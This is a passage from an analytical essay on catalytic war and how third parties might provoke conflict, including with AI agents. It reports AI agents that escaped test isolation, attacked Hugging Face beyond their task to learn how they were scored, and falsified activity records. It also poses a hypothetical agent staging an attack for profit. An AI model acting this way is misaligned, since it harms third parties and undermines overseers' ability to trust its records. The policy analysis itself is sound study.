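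Until the deception is exposed, what the victim learns from each attack can help the provoker. A victim that mistakes ten staged intrusions for its rival's work will be angrier and more suspicious when the eleventh comes. Lohn also warns that more attacks raise the chance that one does more damage than its author intended, although they give defenders more chances to notice and disrupt the operation.

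The risk of identification also grows with each attempt. If the provoker has a 2 per cent chance of being identified in each attempt, the chance of being identified at least once in a hundred independent attempts is 87 per cent. Repetition therefore suits a movement with little to lose much better than a state whose cities could be attacked in retaliation.

### Three break-ins by AI agents

Agents have already broken into real organisations, and three cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what they can do and how long it takes to trace them. None was a third-party provocation. In one, people used agents to spy. In the other two, agents went beyond the tasks set by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to start a conflict.

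| Incident | Who ordered the break-in | Purpose | How long it took to trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, detected September 2025 | Human operators, allegedly working for the Chinese state | Stealing information | Ten days for the AI company to map the campaign |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Learning how a test was scored | A week after the attack ended |
| Australian government systems, June 2026 | Nobody | Completing a health research task | About two months for OpenAI to find, and 84 days before it told Australia |

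The espionage campaign shows how little human labour an attack may need. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It was aimed at roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

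The operators mostly used ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, which left few distinctive clues about who they were. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. A provoker would have the same problem if an agent wrongly reported that it had planted evidence.

Anthropic detected the campaign because the model ran on its service. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not publish the evidence for that judgement. Nothing suggests that somebody framed China, but outsiders cannot check, and an American victim would readily believe China was responsible. Developers seem to have a good view of how the models they host are misused. An index of threat research links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to more than thirty labels of the kind the company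 uses for suspected attackers.

### How Hugging Face found its attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automated scoring worked.

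Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they gave the agents access. Repetition worked because the agents could see at once which attempts had succeeded and were not stopped in time despite their failures. Hugging Face said in Fortune that agents increase both the number of routes an attacker can try and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret".

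Hugging Face used AI to interpret that evidence and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then ran a downloadable model on its own computers. Downloadable models can therefore help investigators as well as provokers.

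Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could not say whether the agents used a hosted model whose safeguards had been defeated or a downloaded model that had none. The main model was in fact an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity on its research computers. On 20 July they found that credentials collected by OpenAI's agents matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

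The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since an outside attacker might have broken into OpenAI and launched the attack from its computers. The two companies became confident because they compared private records. In a catalytic plot, an innocent rival would have good reason to share its records, but the provoker would not. Solving such a plot would therefore probably take longer than the week this case took.

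Some errors took longer to correct. On 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of outside software that the agents had used. An unknown outsider had set up the software and given it the name of an existing security test. The people who maintained OpenAI's test had not been involved.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the activity transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. There was so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Logs are much better evidence if the agent cannot alter them.

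### The Australian breach and an honest false denial

On 18 June 2026 another OpenAI agent gained access to four Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

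The timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) shows that technical difficulty did not cause much of the delay. OpenAI discovered the agent's access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, but waited until 10 September to email the responsible agency at a public inbox. Staff read the message the next day, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details a week after that. Emails and texts used in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra. Australian officials directed their anger at OpenAI, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

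Twelve weeks would be far too long for an accused country, since India waited only about two weeks before striking Pakistan in 2019 and 2025. Australia, however, had nothing to retaliate for until it learned of the breach from the email. Unlike a spy, who wants an intrusion to stay hidden, a provoker needs the victim to notice it.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on denials. Suppose Australian investigators had traced the intrusion to OpenAI in July and asked about it. OpenAI would not yet have known, so it might have honestly but wrongly denied responsibility. Between allies, this would be embarrassing. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese military network during a crisis, China might correctly trace it to the United States, and the US government could truthfully say that it had not ordered the intrusion. Each government would have grounds to think the other was lying,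 even though neither had been the victim of a forgery.

### Could an AI system be the provoker?

If such a mistake started a war, the war would be a catalytic effect in Ayson's sense, because nobody intended it. If a government instructed an agent to frame a neighbouring country, the government would be the provoker and the agent its tool. An AI system would itself be the provoker only if it chose a hostile act in order to make two sides fight, and no person had given it that aim.

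Intent in this sense depends on how the system would behave if circumstances changed, and does not require consciousness or malice. Suppose an agent's owner tells it to make money by trading oil, and it stages an attack on a tanker because a war would raise the price. The agent is aiming at war if it would drop the plan on learning that the rivals would only exchange protests, and would try another provocation if the first failed. War is only a means to profit here, just as it was only a means of rescue for the desperate India in Kahn's scenario.

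Investigators could in principle run copies of an AI system under different conditions to learn what goal it was pursuing, which they cannot do with a human suspect. But they would need access to the system. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so it had to rely mostly on records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

Some published scenarios almost describe an AI that provokes a war between rivals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts imagined catastrophes that kill nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill. In one story, a robotics company makes an unauthorised attack on a foreign country's drone facilities. It then secretly launches a cyberattack on its own government, partly to make the government more willing to fight that country. Human executives decide to launch the cyberattack,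 and the plot fails because the government identifies the company as the attacker. The war that follows is between governments and robotics companies.

Their story about AI systems with aims of their own involves no such trick. Two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, announce it, and fight alongside the people who accept their rule. But the method for sorting scenarios would make an AI provoker hard to spot, because each scenario goes into the first category that fits, and states come before AI systems. If an AI system deceived two governments into a nuclear war, the war would count as a catastrophe caused by states, because the governments would intend to kill.

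Kempkey and colleagues consider the reverse, that wars among weaker powers make people more likely to lose control of AI, and call this the most speculative part of their work. Generous and colleagues discuss an uncontrolled AI as a new kind of enemy that might be impossible to deter, because it may not care about sanctions or retaliation. If such an AI were the provoker, that indifference would make L, the loss from being identified, very small.

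That would not remove H, the harm from the war itself. An AI system runs on chips and electricity, which a nuclear war could destroy. The first AI system in Critch and Tsimerman's story worries that a disaster might kill the people who supply its power. Like Kahn's ambitious third nation, a system with that concern would have a reason to avoid the war it hoped to exploit. That reason would weaken if robots could maintain power stations and factories without people, as they eventually do in the story.

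The evidence from 2026 covers only part of what an AI provoker would need. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked an outside company without being told to, because doing so might help with their task. METR found that they recognised this was outside their assignment. They also falsified records, but in the cases METR saw, their written reasoning about this was aimed at deceiving an automated scorer, not people. There is no sign that they wanted to get someone else blamed or to start a conflict. METR did not investigate whether they would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

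OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that arose from impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages passing between agents. It found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controls of its public product. But Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. These judgements are compatible, because OpenAI's finding is reassuring about ordinary customers' agents but much less so about a model that somebody runs without those controls.

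An earlier METR assessment, summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not protect them well against attempts to shut them down. An agent trying to provoke a conflict might not need that protection, because it would have to keep running only until the victim retaliated. But it would have to predict how two governments would react to an attack, and nothing the agents did at Hugging Face or in Australia tested that ability.

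## Defences against third-party provocation

A defence against catalytic war works if it makes any one of the four claims behind it false. A government can do most about the third, that the victim strikes before anyone finds the error. It can't choose its enemies or stop strangers from planting evidence, but it does decide when to strike. Most proposals are therefore meant to make waiting safer or reveal the error sooner. Others are meant to deter the provoker or limit the fighting once it has begun.

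### Making it safe to wait

The oldest remedy is survivable forces, which let their owner wait and still be able to retaliate. Schelling concluded that a retaliatory force that is too small or too exposed makes its owner jumpy, and the enemy knows it. This complicated the case for disarmament, whose supporters often gave accidental war as a reason to have fewer weapons. He also pointed out that preventing accidents costs money, and that skimpy budgets can mean "skimpy protection against malfunction, confusion, and mischief".

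The main objection is still that a survivable force does not reduce the wish to punish. Submarines also make it easier for the provoker Kahn described to stay hidden. Six countries now operate nuclear-powered submarines armed with ballistic missiles, and each country that acquires them so that it can wait before retaliating becomes another suspect in an unattributed attack.

Governments can also slow their own procedures, most obviously by giving up the option of launching missiles on warning. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed this in 1970 at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), their negotiations on nuclear weapons. *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (Lambert, 1973) reconstructs the exchange from American telegrams. On 27 April the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that thanks to early warning an attacker might find the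 missile silos already empty. On 12 May his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether he meant that a government should launch on the basis of a warning that could be wrong. Smith said the United States wanted forces that could survive an attack so that it would not have to launch on warning.

The Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov privately complained to an American general that he, as a military man, should have known the answer. He said the Soviets had been using doctrine from American manuals. Smith then quoted the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who had just called launching on warning a "very dangerous strategy" and hoped no administration would adopt it. Smith invited the Soviets to make a similar statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification, and another Soviet delegate later said his side considered the question closed.

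Within ten years the United States had the option of launching on warning. A declaration of patience does not bind the next government, and the other side cannot verify it. More drastic steps, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, are easier to verify but create a new danger. In a crisis both sides would hurry to put the warheads back, and each would see the other doing so.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is a sensible precaution against a machine launching weapons by itself, but it offers less protection against a third party that deceives the humans making the decision.

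James Johnson's remedies mostly belong here too. His article for the Modern War Institute groups them by purpose:

- making nuclear weapons safer and hardening their systems against cyberattack
- improving command and control, for example with backup systems, better launch protocols and authentication codes
- containing the consequences of errors, through staff training and collective monitoring of events

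These measures would help most against an intruder who tries to make a warning system show a false attack, but would do little for a government that has correctly detected a massacre and wrongly blamed its neighbour. Johnson warns that technical fixes may introduce new weaknesses. He also doubts the value of a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, since armed groups and hackers working for states could ignore it. He suggests using social media as an independent check on official threat assessments, but in one of his own scenarios a third party floods those platforms with false satellite images.

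### Visitors, and standing down together

Schelling's other proposals required the enemy's cooperation. He thought that after an accident or mischief, the two powers might not be able to establish what had happened, but each could show that it was not treating the event as the start of a war. Even a message asking the other side to "sit still until the dust settles" might help, because the government receiving it would have less to guess about.

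Schelling also wanted observers ready to travel at short notice. In February 1960 Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, had suggested that during a major crisis observers might help to verify that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. Schelling recognised that observers might help an enemy to aim at the weapons they inspected, or reveal when those weapons were temporarily out of action. But he expected governments in an emergency to accept inspection they would never tolerate in ordinary times, provided the other side accepted it too. The observers would see only what their hosts invited them to inspect, and would report to their own governments.

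This idea is still useful, because an in-person inspection by someone the victim has chosen is much harder to fake than a video of submarines in port.

If both sides go on extraordinary alert, they then need a way to stand down. The alert protects them from a surprise attack, but it also makes accidents and false alarms more likely, and whoever relaxes first is exposed. Schelling called for a "synchronized relaxation", on a schedule worked out in advance as far as possible.

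A schedule for standing down in small, matched steps reduces the incentive to strike first. Under the earlier rule, a side prefers to strike if it thinks the probability of being attacked is above F/S, the damage it would suffer if it struck first divided by the damage it would suffer if it were struck first. Suppose S is 100, and F falls steadily from 95 when both sides are equally ready to 40 when the striker is on full alert and its rival has stood down completely. If one side stands down all at once, the other needs to be only 40 per cent sure of an attack to prefer striking. If both stand down in ten equal steps and neither gets more than one step ahead, F never falls below 89.5, so either side would have to be almost 90 per cent sure.

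Reassurance of this kind can show whether the rival is about to attack. It is much weaker evidence of whether the rival made an attack that has already happened, since a guilty government can show inspectors a quiet airfield as easily as an innocent one can. Governments also have to prepare it before a crisis. Schelling admitted that nobody could design the ideal scheme for an emergency that had not yet occurred, and asked only for trained people and flexible arrangements. He also thought that coming close enough to war might make governments suddenly want serious arms control, which they could adopt in time only if somebody had already worked out the measures.

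### A superpower pact against provokers

The boldest proposal came from the Soviet negotiator Semenov, who asked for measures to reduce the chance of war through "provocative attack by a third party", meaning catalytic war. His request appears in a telegram Smith sent on 30 April, which is summarised in the notes to Smith (1970), *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*. The letter itself, written in May, told President Richard Nixon that the Americans would soon present their views on accidents, unauthorised launches and "provocative attack".

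Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. If neither superpower's submarines came near the other's coast, a missile fired from near either coast would more probably have come from a third party. The limit would also have kept American submarines further from Soviet targets, so Moscow had reason to want it even without the risk of third-party provocation.

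Washington was wary from the start. Lambert notes that Smith's superiors had him revise his 12 May statement so that it did not imply any joint American and Soviet system for dealing with accidental or unauthorised launches.

By early July Semenov had handed Smith a note at a concert. According to *Cold Dawn*, the journalist John Newhouse's 1973 history of the talks, the note said that if the two governments learned someone was planning a provocative act, they would act jointly to prevent it, and if they learned too late, they would join in punishing the culprit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 9 July records Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note "seemed almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. Dobrynin answered that the delegation in Vienna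 had drafted it, that he had doubted it himself, and that the clause would not be a sticking point. He said Moscow's political concern was to have an agreement on provocative attack.

China was very probably the main target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and an American record published by the National Security Archive describes a KGB officer asking how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. Newhouse thought the proposal was clearly aimed at China. American officials also connected the subjects, since the State Department's *Index* to the published papers on SALT lists three documents under China and provocative attacks. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" in June beside a report that Moscow might limit missile defences to stopping attacks by third countries, according to the source notes in the State Department's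 *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Still, Semenov's request in April named no country, and a pact against nuclear provokers could have applied to Britain and France as well.

On 9 July Kissinger told Dobrynin that the political side of the Soviet ideas would significantly change the international order, was too important for arms negotiators, and should be taken up by the two governments at a higher level. He did not refuse outright, and he used the point to press for a summit. Nixon had also decided against signing any part of a SALT agreement separately. On 20 July Kissinger was willing to explore measures that concerned only the two countries, such as notice of an unauthorised launch or a mass flight of bombers, but not matters affecting third countries, such as the concert note.

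His objections were about alliances and bargaining. Neither man seems to have raised another problem in these meetings, which is that a promise to punish provokers together works only if the parties can correctly identify the provoker. If Moscow had wanted American help against China, or at least American consent to an attack, a pact meant to prevent catalytic war would have given it a reason to stage a Chinese provocation and then invoke the pact.

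### What the agreements of 1971 and 1973 kept

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War on 30 September 1971. Each side must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applies when warning systems detect unidentified objects or when someone appears to be interfering with those systems. The agreement does not mention alliances, punishment or provocation by a third party, but the duty to notify would cover Kahn's unidentified submarine and the hacker in Johnson's first scenario. If both capitals reported interference on the same day, each would have grounds to suspect a third party.

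A second agreement, signed the same day, moved the hotline between Washington and Moscow to satellites. The weakness of these measures is that a guilty government will deny having fired, just as an innocent one would. A notification is more credible when it includes something the other side can check, such as the time and place of an explosion that its own sensors also detected.

The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War went further, though Kissinger worked hard to limit its scope. The CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records that on 15 May he secretly gave Chinese diplomats the latest draft, with American comments and the earlier Soviet version. The Soviet text would have required the superpowers to consult whenever relations between two other countries seemed to risk a nuclear conflict. The American revision limited this to cases in which the superpowers might fight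 each other or one of them might fight a third country. According to the comments, Washington wanted to avoid a "condominium", meaning joint superpower rule over everyone else, and any implied right to interfere in other countries' quarrels.

What remained fits a catalytic crisis well, because it required the superpowers to consult each other immediately if a third country's actions threatened to bring them into a nuclear war. Kissinger told the Chinese that the duty to consult could also be used against the Soviet Union. If the Soviets attacked somebody without consulting first, they would have broken a legal obligation, which would give the United States a basis for joint action against them. China still denounced the agreement as an attempt at nuclear hegemony.

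The first serious test came within four months, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, suggested that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide on the night of 24 October, before any real consultation. The crisis passed quickly, but a third party still has a chance to provoke a conflict if leaders raise the alert before they talk.

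### The senators' crisis centres

Third-party attack came back into American policy through the Senate. In the early 1980s Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked Strategic Air Command how well the superpowers could recognise a nuclear attack that a third party had disguised as the work of one of them, and the answer did not reassure him. With John Warner, a Republican from Virginia, he led a working group that in 1983 proposed crisis centres in Washington and Moscow, partly because of the danger of catalytic war. Among other things, the staff would have discussed what to do if terrorists set off a nuclear weapon, exchanged information about groups trying to get one, and stayed in contact during an incident.

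The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed to in September 1987, and opened the following year, were more modest. Each side staffs its own center, and the centers have mainly passed on routine notifications, such as notice of missile tests, and the data that arms control treaties require. Officials in Washington had not wanted a second channel competing with the hotline and the diplomats in an emergency, which was a reasonable worry because two channels can carry different messages. But avoiding a second channel also meant dropping the part of the plan that dealt most directly with a disguised attack.

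In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centres for questions about cyber incidents that might threaten national security, which is closer to Nunn's original concern. This is the existing measure best suited to an incident in which an AI agent breaks into a network and leaves Russian code behind. The United States and China have no equivalent. They have had a defence telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

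### Finding the right culprit sooner

Better identification makes the victim less likely to blame its rival and the provoker more likely to face consequences for the attempt. As of 2026, some of the measures partly exist.

| Measure | Already in use | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forensics | National laboratories and archives of material | An archive that rival governments share |
| Signed records of where media came from | A voluntary standard in some cameras, phones and editing software | Routine signing of official messages in a crisis |
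| Identifiers for AI agents | Signatures on some companies' agents when they visit websites | A common identifier tied to a responsible person |
| Retained logs | Whatever each developer chooses to keep | A minimum period and protection against tampering |
| Disclosure by developers | Reports of the gravest incidents to authorities in California | A duty to warn the injured party, including a foreign government |

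A shared forensic archive would let a suspect and its accuser compare debris with the same samples. Governments resist it because samples of weapons material reveal how they build their bombs. They also have a reason to hide losses, because since the 2000s the United States has promised to hold "fully accountable" any state that helps terrorists get or use weapons of mass destruction. That threat might deter a deliberate supplier. But a state that has lost plutonium through carelessness may be afraid to say so, and its silence could leave an innocent country under suspicion.

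Sharing other evidence has a similar difficulty. Suppose the victim is 60 per cent sure that its rival attacked, and the rival offers to open its records. If an innocent rival would do this 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent of the time, the victim's suspicion should fall to 20 per cent. But a guilty rival that expects the victim to refuse can make the offer safely, so the offer is then only weak evidence of innocence. Accepting is often the best way to find out whether the offer is sincere. Pakistan's proposal of a neutral investigation in 2025 could have come from either an innocent or a guilty state, and India's refusal left the question open.

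Demands for a joint investigation can also be a step towards war. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary demanded that its officials take part in Serbia's inquiry into the Sarajevo murders. Serbia accepted most of the ultimatum but rejected this demand, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

Unlike detectors, which look for signs of forgery, signed media records document a file's origin and edits. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or program attaches this record to the file with a cryptographic signature, which breaks if anyone alters the file. If this cut the chance that a guilty rival could produce convincing video of its submarines in port from 0.5 to 0.2, such a video would lower the victim's suspicion in the earlier example from 60 to 30 per cent, instead of only to 52.

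A signature shows which device or organisation signed a file, but not whether the scene in front of the lens was real, and a government controls its own cameras. The devices can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates behind its new signing service after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign a picture it had not taken. Most genuine pictures have no signature, and nobody would expect one on a stolen recording of generals planning a war, the kind of evidence that matters in Johnson's last scenario.

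Agent identifiers have the same limit. In 2024, researchers led by Alan Chan proposed that an agent carry a credential linking it to the system it runs on and to somebody responsible for it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites so that their owners can recognise it. But a provoker would run an agent without an identifier or, worse, with one stolen from a company in the rival's country. The stolen identifier would then be another piece of planted evidence. Identifiers are more useful for clearing the innocent and for catching mistakes that an agent's owner would want to know about, as when agents strayed from OpenAI's tests in 2026.

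How long developers keep their logs may matter more. If OpenAI had deleted its records after thirty days, it might never have found its agent's intrusion into Australian government systems. Long retention costs money and exposes users' private conversations to theft or government scrutiny. Developers could compromise by keeping full records only of what agents do on other people's systems. They also need to store the records where the agents can't access them.

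Even a perfect log won't help if the company keeps it to itself. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers physical harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so an agent that enters a foreign ministry's network and hurts nobody could fall outside it. Even if the company did report the intrusion, the state agency would have no duty to tell the foreign ministry. OpenAI was slow to tell even Australia, an ally. If a company's agent had entered a Chinese military network, lawyers, and probably officials, would advise the company to say nothing.

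In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents, including embarrassing ones. The lack of a similar promise for AI agents seems the most useful gap to close. Governments would have to make commitments on behalf of companies, and companies would have to report incidents within hours, based on incomplete evidence. Some early reports would be wrong, and mistakenly admitting responsibility could be dangerous, but less so than waiting twelve weeks to make an accurate admission.

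### When patience protects the attacker

All the measures for slowing down retaliation have a drawback that benefits the victim's real enemy more than Kahn's provoker. If a government promises never to retaliate until it has proof of who attacked, a third party gains nothing by framing the government's rival. But the rival can now disguise its own attack as a third party's and expect to escape retaliation.

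A little arithmetic shows when a government can deter both. Let r be the chance that it retaliates against its rival after an ambiguous attack, and assume that retaliation means war. G, L, q and T are the provoker's gain, loss if identified, chance of identification and costs, as before. A rival that attacks in disguise gains B and loses R if the victim retaliates. The victim deters both of them only if

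B/R < r < (qL + T)/G

If B = 10, R = 100, G = 10 and L = 100, and we ignore T, the rival holds back when r is above 10 per cent. A provoker whose chance of being identified, q, is 2 per cent holds back when r is below 20 per cent, so any r between 10 and 20 per cent deters both. If a better disguise lowers q to 0.5 per cent, the provoker holds back only when r is below 5 per cent, and no value of r deters both.

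The way out is to stop treating r as a single number, because a government that investigates before it acts can be much more likely to retaliate against a guilty rival than against an innocent one. If the probabilities are 60 and 3 per cent, the rival expects to lose 60 for a gain of 10, and even the well-disguised provoker expects to lose 0.5 and gain only 0.3, so both should hold back. A weaker investigation that achieves only 30 and 10 per cent still deters the rival but not that provoker, who now expects to gain 1 and lose 0.5. Raising q from 0.5 to just above 1 per cent would deter the provoker again, and a serious investigation might well raise q that much.

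This is the case for delaying retaliation without giving it up. The main alternatives compare as follows.

| What the victim plans to do | Effect on a third party | Effect on a disguised rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate without proof | Little hope of starting a war | A free attempt if it can hide the proof | Invites disguise |
| Keep everyone guessing | Some hope | Some risk | An innocent rival may strike first out of fear |
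| Retaliate later, when the evidence justifies it | Little hope if the investigation is good | Risk that grows as evidence comes in | Forces and leaders must survive the wait |
| Hit back a little at once, and perhaps more later | A small conflict it can aggravate | An immediate cost | May punish the innocent |
| Disperse forces at once, and decide on punishment later | Hope of a mutual alarm | Less chance of a successful second strike | Looks like preparation for an attack |

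Schelling's position was close to the third row of the table, with some elements of the fourth. He wanted retaliation in "impressive but measured doses", which requires a government to keep control of its surviving forces for hours, days or longer. He wanted an enemy who feared an accidental war to believe that the United States would respond carefully, rather than instantly try to destroy everyone who might have been involved. He thought that if a war did begin through an error, ending it should matter more than revenge.

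Schelling called planning for a controlled response a genuine dilemma, because an enemy who expects one may decide that starting a war is less dangerous than it had seemed. He did not find this objection conclusive, because a threat of instant and total punishment does nothing to calm an enemy who already believes an attack is coming.

Another difficulty with delay is that the evidence may never be good enough. France took ten years to accuse Russia formally over TV5Monde, and few governments could keep a threat of military retaliation credible for that long. The victim should not announce a deadline either, because a guilty rival would then know how long it had to keep its secret. It might do better to promise what it will do in the meantime and leave the timing of the punishment open. It could promise to demand records, invite inspectors, examine the debris and position its forces so that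 they are protected without threatening anyone.

A government can also promise patience after a small attack without promising it after a large one, because a third party might manage one or two nuclear explosions but not a strike by hundreds of missiles. The rival could exploit this promise by keeping its own attack small. But two explosions would leave the victim's survivable forces intact and give its investigators years to find the culprit, so the rival would seem to gain little while risking retaliation.

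Waiting for proof does more harm when attacks are small and repeated. A state that sponsors gunmen or hackers can gain from each raid, and if its victim always waits for proof, the raids can continue indefinitely. Many Indians saw their country's restraint after 2008 this way, and their government has since abandoned it for that reason. A country in that position could still wait longer before using missiles while immediately imposing milder, reversible penalties, such as expelling diplomats or suspending trade. If the accusation proved wrong, it could lift the penalties and apologise.
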